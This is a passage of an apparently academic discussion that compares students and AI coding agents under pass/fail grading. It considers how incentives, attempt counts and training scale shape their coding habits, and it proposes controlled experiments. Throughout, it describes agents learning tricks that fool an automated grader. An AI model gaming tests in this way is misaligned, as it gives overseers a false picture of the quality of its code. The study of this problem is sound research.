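The evidence is strongest for incentives. Baniassad and colleagues changed the marking rules for similar groups of students, who then submitted more carefully. Ke and colleagues changed the reward for the same models on the same data, and the models made much smaller repairs. Incentives can therefore change habits in both people and models, even if they don't explain the whole difference between the two.

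Smith and colleagues came closest to comparing different learners under the same incentive. They found no significant difference between GenProg and student programmers, but this is weak evidence about current agents because GenProg had no model of human code and the students were beginners. A fairer study would compare experienced programmers with current agents, give both only test results as feedback, and have reviewers judge the code without knowing who wrote it.

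The number of attempts could matter a lot. Suppose one attempt in a thousand happens to fool the grader. A team that makes nine attempts has a 0.9% chance of finding the trick. A training run with a million attempts would produce it about a thousand times even if that rate stayed constant, and each success would make the trick more likely in later attempts. But people don't search at random. They can work out a trick or hear about it from a friend, and they can decide not to use it. None of the student studies varied only the number of attempts, so they can't show how much it matters for people.

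A sceptic could reply that a person trained through millions of pass/fail trials might end up with the same habits as an agent. This is a strong objection, because nobody has had that much practice. Even ten graded attempts a day, 250 days a year, would add up to only 100,000 over a 40-year career. Programming contests give the objection some support, because they encourage opaque code. But a person who writes such code in a contest may write clearly at work, where colleagues have to read it. To find out whether contest habits last, researchers would have to follow contestants into their jobs.

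If the objection is right, the difference between people and agents is less fundamental, but pass/fail training is no more likely to preserve the norms. People would follow them partly because of their working conditions, which a model doesn't acquire by learning from their code. Developers could test this by training copies of the same model on the same tasks and adding one constraint at a time, such as a reviewer, a penalty for extra code, or later tasks that build on the agent's own work. The objection predicts that these constraints should help preserve even some norms that the reward doesn't measure directly.
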